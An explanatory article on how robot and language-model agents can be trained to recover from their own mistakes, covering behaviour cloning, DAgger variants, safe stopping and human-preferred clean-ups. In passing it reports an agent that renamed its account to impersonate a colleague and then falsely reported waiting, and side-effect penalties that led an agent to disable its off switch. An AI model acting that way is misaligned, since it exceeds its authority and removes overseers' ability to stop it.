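# Teaching Agents to Recover Safely After They Have Begun to Go Wrong

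## Why agents trained on good examples recover badly

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment and observes the results. A robot arm is an agent, and so is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) once it can run commands on a computer and read the output. Both learn largely from examples that mostly show a task going well. Recovery is whatever an agent does after it has begun to go wrong, such as getting back to a point from which it can finish, or limiting the damage and stopping. Good examples contain very little recovery, so an agent can be skilled at a task and still handle its own first mistake badly.

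### Learning to place a cup by copying

Suppose a robot arm has to place a cup on a saucer. Several times a second, it receives a camera image and makes a small movement. The arm's policy is the learned rule that turns each image into a movement. To produce the policy, an engineer asks a skilled person to steer the arm through the task by remote control, perhaps two hundred times, and records every attempt. Each recording is called a demonstration. A trajectory is the sequence of images and movements in a single attempt, whether the person or the policy is in control.

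The engineer then trains a neural network on the recordings to output, for each image, the movement the person made. This is called behaviour cloning. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe it as a popular and scalable way to teach robots manipulation. It is appealing because nobody has to program the movements or invent a score for a well-placed cup.

The copy is never perfect, though. Suppose the gripper moves a centimetre too far to the left halfway through the task. The next camera image shows the saucer from an angle that appears in none of the two hundred demonstrations, because the person never let the arm get there. The policy still has to output a movement, but its training didn't determine what that movement should be, so this movement is more likely to be wrong than the last one. If it is wrong, the arm ends up even further from the situations in the demonstrations,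 and eventually the cup lands on its side. An off-course state is a situation that the agent reaches through its own errors and that demonstrations rarely contain. Compounding error is the growth of one slip into several as the agent moves through such states.

The person with the remote control knows how to correct a gripper's position by moving it one centimetre to the right, but that knowledge is missing from the recordings. The better the demonstrator, the fewer such corrections the recordings will contain.

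Standard supervised learning assumes that the inputs a network receives in use come from the same source as its training inputs. That is roughly true of a network that labels photographs, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the assumption fails in imitation learning, where each action affects the observations that follow, so a single mistake can lead to observations quite unlike the expert's.

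### The driver who never left the lane

Roboticists ran into this problem early. ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van along roads. In *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, presented in 1988, Pomerleau warned that the network needed examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. That version trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, which could place the road anywhere in the picture. The problem became pressing when Pomerleau wanted the network to learn from a live human driver. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and so rarely demonstrates how to return to it, which the network would sometimes need to do when driving alone.

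Pomerleau described the solution around 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to six degrees off its true heading. The driver had never supplied correct steering directions for these altered images, so Pomerleau calculated the direction that would bring the displaced van back to the point the driver was already aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. This let a driver who never left the lane provide examples of returning to it. After about five minutes of training on human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's maximum, for stretches of up to half a mile.

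Pomerleau doesn't compare ALVINN with a network trained without the shifted images, so ALVINN shows that the recipe works but not how much of the success is due to those images. A much later experiment comes closer to an answer. In *Diffusion Meets DAgger*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a real robot arm with a wrist camera stack cups on a box. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 40% of the time. Success rose to 92% when the researchers added artificial images of what the camera would have shown from slightly wrong positions, each paired with a calculated correcting movement. They credit Pomerleau with the original idea.

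### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a mathematical limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step carry a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Then the expected total cost of the cloned policy, J(π), and that of the expert, J(π\*), satisfy

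J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The bound is T²ε because an agent has T chances to slip, each with an average probability of ε, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. This is the worst case, and the extra cost is lower on many tasks. But Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

Demonstrations held back from training contain only situations the expert encountered, so testing a cloned policy on them estimates ε but doesn't show how the policy behaves once the arm is off course. An engineer may therefore find a reassuringly small ε even if the policy recovers badly.

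If placing the cup takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a slip, the chance of finishing without a slip is 0.99^50, or about 61%. In the other 39% of attempts, how bad the result is depends entirely on what happens after a slip.

Suppose first that the arm cannot recover, so one slip ruins that step and every step after it. Step t then goes well only if the arm has not slipped in the first t steps, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Adding up the chance of a ruined step, 1 − 0.99ᵗ, over all 50 steps gives an average loss of about 10.9 steps, compared with the bound T²ε of 25. Now suppose that each slip ruins three steps, including its own, before the arm recovers. The arm slips 0.5 times on average, so the average loss is at most 1.5 steps. It can be slightly less because a slip near the end has fewer than three steps left to ruin.

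The slip rate is the same in both cases, yet the loss differs by a factor of seven. The gap widens with longer tasks. At 100 steps, the arm that cannot recover loses about 37 steps on average, while the arm that can recover loses at most 3. Halving the slip rate to 0.5%, with no ability to recover, reduces the loss over 50 steps from 10.9 to about 5.9, which is still nearly four times the loss of the arm that slips at 1% but can recover.

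The figure of 1.5 depends on the assumption that the policy still slips only 1% of the time while it is recovering, and behaviour cloning provides no grounds for that assumption. The training data has to include off-course states. One way to get this data is to collect an expert's corrections in the situations that the policy itself reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues. Another is to disturb the expert on purpose while recording.

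Besides compounding error, cloned policies can fail because human demonstrators act partly on what they remember, while many robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a simulated furniture-assembly task to compare how these two problems affect the number of movements a policy should carry out before it takes in a new image. This is a narrower question than why policies fail. Compounding errors mattered, but the demonstrators' use of memory mattered much more. A robot that lacks the memory its demonstrator relied on can go wrong even when the images are familiar, and examples of recovery would not obviously help it.

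### Language-model agents and their own history

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* essentially defines a language-model agent as a language model using tools in a loop, based on feedback from the environment. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions and the user's request. The model responds either with a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Everything earlier stays in the prompt unless the conversation grows so long that the harness has to condense it.

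Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the same loop as a formula:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ).

Each step adds the latest action, a, and the resulting observation, o, to the end of the context. The terms used for the robot arm also apply here. The model is the policy, the tool outputs are the observations, and the transcript of a run is its trajectory.

When the arm slips, the mistake persists in the position of the cup. When a language-model agent deletes the wrong file, the mistake persists in the file system but also in the transcript, which is part of the input to every later decision. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes long jobs in which a wrong identifier or a missing filter enters early, later steps reuse it as though it were correct, and the final output is internally consistent but wrong.

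*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a record of past errors makes new errors more likely, apart from the effect of the bad information it contains. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long transcripts better, but transcripts full of mistakes still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of errors is likely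 to continue with another error.

For such models, the 61% in the cup example would be too high, because it assumes a constant slip rate. But the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Many current agents reason this way, so it would be a mistake to assume that all language models self-condition.

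Gumaan found something similar with tool calls, in six very small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate actions, the models assigned a particular faulty call a probability of 0.06 before trying it. Once the transcript contained that call and its error message, the probability of repeating the call was 0.54. By replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, Gumaan found that the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so misreading the error message could explain only a small part of it. How far this holds for the much larger models that run most serious agents is an open question.

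Evidence from full-scale agents is messier but supports the same conclusion. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the original fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One reason for caution is that a language model did the annotation. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice and correct a mistake.

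### Mistakes of competence and harmful plans

So far the agent has been pursuing an acceptable goal badly, and recovering from such mistakes usually means getting back to the task. If the plan itself is harmful, helping the agent back to its task would make matters worse, even though every step may be skilful. For example, the arm might be told to set a cup of drain cleaner among the drinking glasses and do so steadily, or a language model might be halfway through clear and accurate instructions for making a poison. Such an agent needs to stop, and perhaps to undo what it has already done. Examples of this kind of recovery can also be missing from the training data, because a collection of answers that are good from the first word contains none that begin badly and turn back.

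The boundary between incompetence and a safety failure is not always sharp. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The innocent goal and poor reasoning suggest incompetence, but the agent also altered an identity record it had no authority to change. That would have been a safety failure even if the agent had gone on to find the code.

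## Choosing what a recovery should achieve

Before collecting data to train an agent to recover well, its builder has to decide what a good recovery is. Suppose an office agent is paying forty invoices from a spreadsheet. After the twelfth payment it finds that it has been reading the wrong column, so twelve suppliers have received the wrong amount. A competent accountant might do any of several things next, and the builder has to choose among them.

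### Five things the agent could do

The agent could continue by switching to the right column, paying the other 28 invoices and reporting the twelve errors at the end. This makes sense when the error is small and won't grow while the agent works, and when delay would also do harm. But the agent may have misunderstood its mistake, and could then repeat it on the remaining 28 invoices.

The agent could abort, which means ending the task before the remaining steps are done. Aborting requires very little understanding of what went wrong, which is an advantage because an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to distrust its own diagnosis. However, aborting leaves all twelve wrong payments uncorrected.

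A recovery could undo the damage by putting things back as they were. This works well for a spreadsheet the agent has edited, but badly for money that has left the account. It also throws away any good work done since the mistake and depends on rollback tools that the builder must set up beforehand.

When an agent can't undo an effect, it may help to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. The agent could pay the difference to the suppliers who got too little and request refunds from those who got too much. This doesn't fully restore the earlier state, because the suppliers have seen the error and some may be slow to refund. If the agent makes a mistake while compensating, it also adds a second error.

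The agent could instead hand the problem to a person, who may have authority and background knowledge that it lacks. This is slow, though, and works only if somebody is available and can quickly grasp a situation they haven't been following.

In practice these combine. A sensible agent might stop paying, top up the short payments and ask a manager about the overpaid suppliers.

### When stopping is dangerous

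Aborting can cause harm, although it is a tempting default because it looks like doing nothing. If a robot arm is holding a heavy load, cutting power to its motors may drop the load unless brakes lock the joints. Freezing the arm with the motors on leaves the load hanging over whoever comes to help. Likewise, a program that moves money by subtracting from one account and then adding to another must not stop between the two steps. Databases can group such steps into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect, but a change that spans several separate systems often lacks that protection.

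When a driverless car cannot finish its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The entry *Minimal risk condition* in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. How the car should stop depends on the place and the fault. In BSI's examples, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt immediately.

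It is less clear whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic should count. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state that the driving system can reach given every current fault, including its own. The expected condition is the state that a working driving system ought to reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without this distinction, a driving system could meet the standard by doing whatever it was capable of. The same distinction applies to software agents. An agent that leaks a password and has no permission to change it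 hasn't recovered merely because it used every tool it had.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available, and that its risk may still be unacceptable. They also point out that the rules barely cover what happens after the car has stopped. EU rules let a fully automated car leave the condition only once its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car where it is, sending it back into traffic and "limping" it to a better spot. Moving it is also risky, because the radio link may fail partway or a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane.

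Sometimes, after a car makes an emergency stop, both staying there and moving are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive in places where this would happen, even if it can drive there perfectly well. Their analysis is based on brainstorming sessions about five kinds of fault, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. The advice still applies to software agents, which should avoid starting a change that would be dangerous to abandon in the middle.

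Some of these bad stops have already happened. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents from news reports and public records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The list includes only cases in which stopping caused trouble, so it cannot show how often stopping is the right decision. Regulators have begun to act. According to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026), the US road-safety regulator found a pattern of such interference. Under a new Californian rule, companies face penalties if a car is in the way for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies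 if their vehicles block first responders*).

### Measuring what can still be undone

Whether an agent should undo or compensate depends on whether a way back exists. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a mathematical way to ask this. Their aim was to prevent damage. They wanted an agent that avoids breaking a vase on its way across a room but will still break eggs to make an omelette. To get this, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for the task:

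r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets how much the penalty matters. The penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the vase, which saves only a few steps, but not the large reward from breaking the eggs.

The measure d starts from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there under the best policy. With a smaller γ, slow routes count for less. An action is irreversible if the reachability of the old state from the new one is zero.

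The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over the whole set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S.

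Suppose a room has ten vases that the agent can break but not mend, and states differ only in which vases are intact. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, all reachable from the untouched room. With γ = 1, breaking one vase gives d = 0.5, because it puts half of the states out of reach. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives about 0.999. Each vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before, so an agent that has already broken some has less incentive to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and suitable weights could make every vase count equally.

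The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo the good it has done. An agent that earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have anyway. The researchers call this offsetting. Their preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In small grid worlds, relative reachability with this baseline avoided both problems.

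For recovery, however, that baseline has a drawback. Once a vase is broken, it is broken in the baseline too, so the penalty discourages new damage but gives the agent no reason to repair the vase. A designer who wants repair needs a baseline in which the mistake never happened. Offsetting is then the right behaviour, as when a refund offsets a wrong payment. Putting the rescued vase back was wrong only because the rescue was the task, so somebody still has to specify which effects were mistakes.

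The exact measure also takes too much computation to use outside toy environments, because it compares every pair of states. And "doing nothing" is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the penalty uses that crash as its baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. In another test, some versions of the penalty led the agent to disable its own off switch, so an agent that preserves its options won't necessarily let a person stop it.

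### What people want from a clean-up

Checking reachability can show that an undo is impossible, but often several clean-ups would work, and they differ in speed, thoroughness and disruption. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people which clean-ups they preferred.

They describe a recovery as a trajectory τ that starts in a harmful state and ends in a state s_T. The set S_safe contains the states in which the agent has repaired the harm, or reduced it as far as possible. R(τ), which here means a score and not reachability, expresses how highly people value the whole path. The best recovery policy is then

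π\* = arg max_π E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe.

In words, it is the policy whose path has the highest value on average, among those that end somewhere safe. The researchers assume that a perfect detector has labelled the starting state as harmful. That is a large assumption, given how often the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs ignored evidence of their errors.

To find out what people value, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had done harm, and then generated possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew up eight attributes from these explanations. Another 230 people rated pairs of plans on each attribute from 1 to 5 and chose the better plan. The full paper gives the number of judgments as 1,130 throughout, while the project's website and the study's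 conference listing give 1,150, a difference too small to matter for the findings.

The researchers then estimated how each rating affected which plan people chose. A positive coefficient means a higher rating made people more likely to choose the plan, with the other seven ratings held constant.

| Attribute | What it measures | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent can carry out the plan | 0.258 | 0.001 |
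| Focus | Whether it targets the core problem without overreach | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| Side harms | How well it avoids new harm | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Communication | How well it informs the people affected | 0.086 | 0.230 |
| Autonomy | How far it respects the user's choices | 0.054 | 0.490 |
| Likelihood of success | How likely it is to work | −0.023 | 0.804 |
| Long-term resolution | How well it prevents a recurrence | −0.082 | 0.237 |
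| Comprehensiveness | How fully it deals with every harm | −0.319 | 0.002 |

People preferred fast, focused plans, and each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds of choosing a plan by about 27%. The weight people gave each quality also varied with the subject. For example, autonomy and communication mattered more in scenarios about mental-health support, and speed mattered more in traffic routing.

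The table gives reason for caution because likelihood of success had no detectable effect, yet hardly anyone would knowingly pick a plan that won't work. The ratings are probably correlated, since a quick and simple plan also looks likely to succeed, and a regression has trouble separating the effects of correlated ratings. So the negative figure for comprehensiveness doesn't prove that people dislike thoroughness in itself.

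Annotators also agreed very little. When two people judged the same pair of plans, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both people chose each plan half the time, they would agree on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but it could equally be noise from people skimming long, similar plans. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help separate the two explanations.

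### Testing the preferences on a real desktop

The researchers used the judgments to train a reward model, a small language model that scores plans by how much people would like them. When an agent has to recover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a 2025 model from Anthropic) writes ten plans, the reward model ranks them, and the agent follows the top-ranked plan. A second version replaces the reward model with GPT-4.1, which compares the plans using a written rubric of the eight attributes. The base agent gets no plan.

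Li and colleagues tested all three on BackBench, their set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches, each with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right place and tells the people concerned.

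People watched pairs of recorded recoveries and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers converted these choices into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. The reward-model version scored 120 points above the base agent and 45 above the rubric version. This means people would prefer it to the base agent about 67% of the time and to the rubric version about 57% of the time.

The lead over the base agent is statistically significant, but its cause is less certain. No agent in the comparison followed a plan picked at random from the ten, so some of the gain may come from having any plan at all. The reward model's 45-point lead over the rubric is within the margin of error, and when GPT-4.1 judged the same recoveries, it favoured the rubric version about 60% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a trained reward model beats a written rubric. Some of the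 preference for faster recoveries also comes from the instructions, which told people to prefer the faster agent whenever two achieved the same result.

### Whether preference is the right standard

There is a decent case for asking people what a recovery should achieve. Users have to live with the result, and technical facts alone can't determine how much lost work is acceptable to finish a repair an hour sooner. A thorough recovery can also do damage, since an agent that reinstalls an operating system to remove one bad program may destroy more than it saves.

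Suppose an agent has installed a malicious update that adds the computer to a network of hijacked machines. Li and colleagues list responses that range from disconnecting the computer and killing the malicious process to wiping the disk, changing every password and checking the rest of the network. Disconnecting the computer and killing the process stops the visible attack, but the danger remains if the attacker has already copied the passwords, and someone comparing two written plans may not notice it. The annotators could program, but that doesn't mean they had experience of break-ins. The user's preference also doesn't cover everyone affected, such as the owners of the websites that the hijacked machine was attacking.

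The study's formula handles safety better than the system built from it, because the formula uses preference only to rank paths that end in a safe state. The system follows the plan with the highest score without separately checking where that plan ends. The human comparisons on BackBench show which recovery people judged better, but not whether either one left the computer safe.

A builder could restore the missing condition by having specialists write down, for each kind of harm, what must be true when the recovery ends. After a password theft, for instance, the password must be new and every open session closed. The builder would then use preferences only to choose among plans that meet the requirement. As with the expected condition in the driving debate, the requirement depends on the harm, not on the agent's abilities. An agent that cannot meet it should limit the damage and hand over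 to a person who can.

Speed and thoroughness conflict less when an agent can recover in steps instead of choosing between two complete plans. For example, it can disconnect a compromised computer within seconds and leave the slower decision about wiping the disk to the owner.

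## Collecting human corrections of the agent's own mistakes

Once a builder has decided what a good recovery is, the agent needs examples of it. Builders can't record them all in advance, because they don't know which off-course states the agent will reach until it runs. The natural solution is to let the agent run until it goes wrong, then have an expert demonstrate how to recover. This produces on-policy data, meaning data from the situations that the agent's current policy leads to.

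### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For the arm that places cups, it works like this:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The engineer runs that policy and records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. For each recorded situation, the expert supplies the movement they would have made there.
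4. The engineer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left in step 2, the data will now include the camera image from that position, paired with a movement to the right.

The first few policies may be so poor that they mostly reach situations a better policy would never reach. DAgger therefore has an optional setting, β, the probability that the expert's action replaces the policy's at any given step. It starts high and shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

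Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. With plain behaviour cloning, extra laps of data did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger used one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, here a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations never included Mario pressed against a wall. DAgger collected that situation as soon as the policy reached it, and later policies got free.

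### What the guarantee says

The earlier bound for behaviour cloning allowed an extra cost of T²ε. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies it produces satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + a constant.

J is again the expected total cost and T the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the cloning bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the expert visits, but here it is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve across the situations that DAgger's successive policies visited, including off-course ones.

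The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Later theorists call this recoverability, which is slightly confusing because a low value means mistakes are easy to recover from.

In outline, the proof compares attempts in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the policy one more action to choose. On average the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε, and a wrong choice adds at most u to the total cost, because the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from full expert control to full policy control takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. The constant covers the gap between the policy DAgger finds and the best one available.

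Suppose the task has 100 steps, the error rate is 0.01 and the expert can repair any single mistake at a cost of 3. DAgger's bound on the extra cost is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3, plus the constant. The quadratic bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because no attempt can cost more than 100. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because an error rate of 0.01 is harder to achieve when off-course states are included.

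Now suppose that a single mistake can ruin the whole task, so u is 100. DAgger's bound becomes 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, and the advantage is gone. Corrections can teach an agent to recover only when recovery is possible. A robot arm can push back a cup it has nudged sideways, but even a perfect expert can't restore one that has fallen off the table and smashed. Similarly, a software agent can repeat a mistyped search but can't recover a database after deleting the only copy. Corrections may still lower ε by making the agent less likely to take such an irreversible action.

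The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u times T, which would mean hundreds of rounds in this example. The kart needed 15, so the theory probably overestimates the number required here.

### Why people label badly when they aren't in control

Step 3 asks for something people are bad at. It is like trying to keep a moving car in its lane with a steering wheel that isn't connected to anything. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and in basic DAgger it doesn't respond to them. They worry that this degrades the labels. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that constant labelling also soon exhausts a human driver.

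Using the expert's action at random steps is hardly better, because the steering wheel then works only some of the time. Drivers feel this as a delay in the steering and respond by overcorrecting. Kelly and colleagues compare this overcorrection to the oscillations that pilots can cause while trying to steady an aircraft.

People have difficulty working out the correct labels for a robot arm's actions. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person can relabel a recorded drive with a joystick or steering wheel, but that there is no obvious way to do this for an arm with many joints.

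Kelly and colleagues' solution, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets the person take full control. The policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then steers back to safety without interference and hands control back when they see fit. Only the person's actions during these takeovers, called interventions, go into the training data, so nearly all of the new data shows recovery.

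Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave around. All three policies started from the same 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or cloning. DAgger's policy became erratic in the later rounds, when the driver's steering took effect less than half of the time. They suspect that the apparent steering delay spoiled the labels, though they didn't test this directly.

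Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, and the researchers say there was too little driving for statistical confidence.

HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot all the time, so one person can't watch twenty robots. Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable wherever an expert can't spot and respond to danger fast enough.

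### Letting the machine request help

If software could detect when the policy was about to fail, the operator could do something else until then. Several algorithms are designed to do this, and they differ mainly in the warning sign they use.

SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho, trains a second network to predict whether the policy's next action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The expert takes over when the network predicts that it will. The network uses only the camera image, so the expert can rest while it predicts agreement.

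*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains a group of networks on the same task. The networks tend to disagree more where training data is sparse, so disagreement is a rough sign that a situation is unfamiliar. The policy may act only if its networks agree and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert to supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) also notes. The method makes training safer but doesn't save much labour, and Menda and colleagues say that they weren't aiming to reduce the number of expert queries.

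Hand-overs have a cost of their own. Somebody who has been answering email needs time to reach the controls and work out what the robot is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the operator's burden as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, L is the time lost at each switch, and D is the number of actions the person performs. The unit of time is one action. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. With L = 5, that is 120 against 40 for the same amount of steering.

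SafeDAgger tends to burden the person with frequent switches, since control returns to the policy as soon as the prediction dips below the threshold and may come straight back to the person. LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's trigger but returns control to the policy only when the person's movements are very close to those the policy would have made. In three simulated walking and running tasks, this reduced switches by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger. The supervisor in those tests was another trained program, which doesn't get tired or distracted as a person would.

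The difference between the policy's actions and the expert's is also a poor measure of danger. A different path hardly matters while a gripper is moving through empty air, but a few millimetres matter a lot when it is closing on a handle. Unfamiliarity is an incomplete measure too, because a policy can still fail at a tricky step it has seen many times.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests human help when a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several networks, and risk as 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will finish the task from that state. The operator sets a budget, such as requesting help at 1% of steps, and the software picks thresholds to match.

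The ThriftyDAgger paper compares its method with other rules on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The takeovers and human actions below are averages per successful training attempt, and the final column shows how the trained policy did without help.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
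| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | None | None | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | The operator's judgement | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the expert's action | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted difference, with a stricter test for handing back | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk, within a budget | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with the fewest takeovers, but it needed more than twice as many human actions as any rival. By the burden formula, it burdens the operator less than LazyDAgger only if L, the time lost per switch, is at least about 26 actions. Against SafeDAgger, the break-even point is about 4 actions. These estimates use the averages above and assume two switches per takeover. The formula leaves out the time an HG-DAgger operator spends just watching.

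Both triggers, novelty and risk, seem to matter, since successes fell from 73 to 49 when the researchers removed either one. But part of ThriftyDAgger's lead may come from having more human data, and the table doesn't show how much is due to that and how much to better timing.

In a second experiment, closer to real working conditions, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. Under the machine-triggered rules, they also played a memory card game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, against 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. This time ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest human actions. So HG-DAgger is a reasonable choice for one person with one robot and nothing else to do, but the case for automatic requests gets stronger as the number of robots grows. The comparison didn't include EnsembleDAgger.

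### Two recent systems

Newer robots mostly use the human-gated version. RoboCopilot, for example, is a two-armed robot on wheels that an operator can control with a pair of motorized control arms. While the policy is running, the control arms copy the robot's pose, so the operator can grab them and take over at any moment without making the robot jerk.

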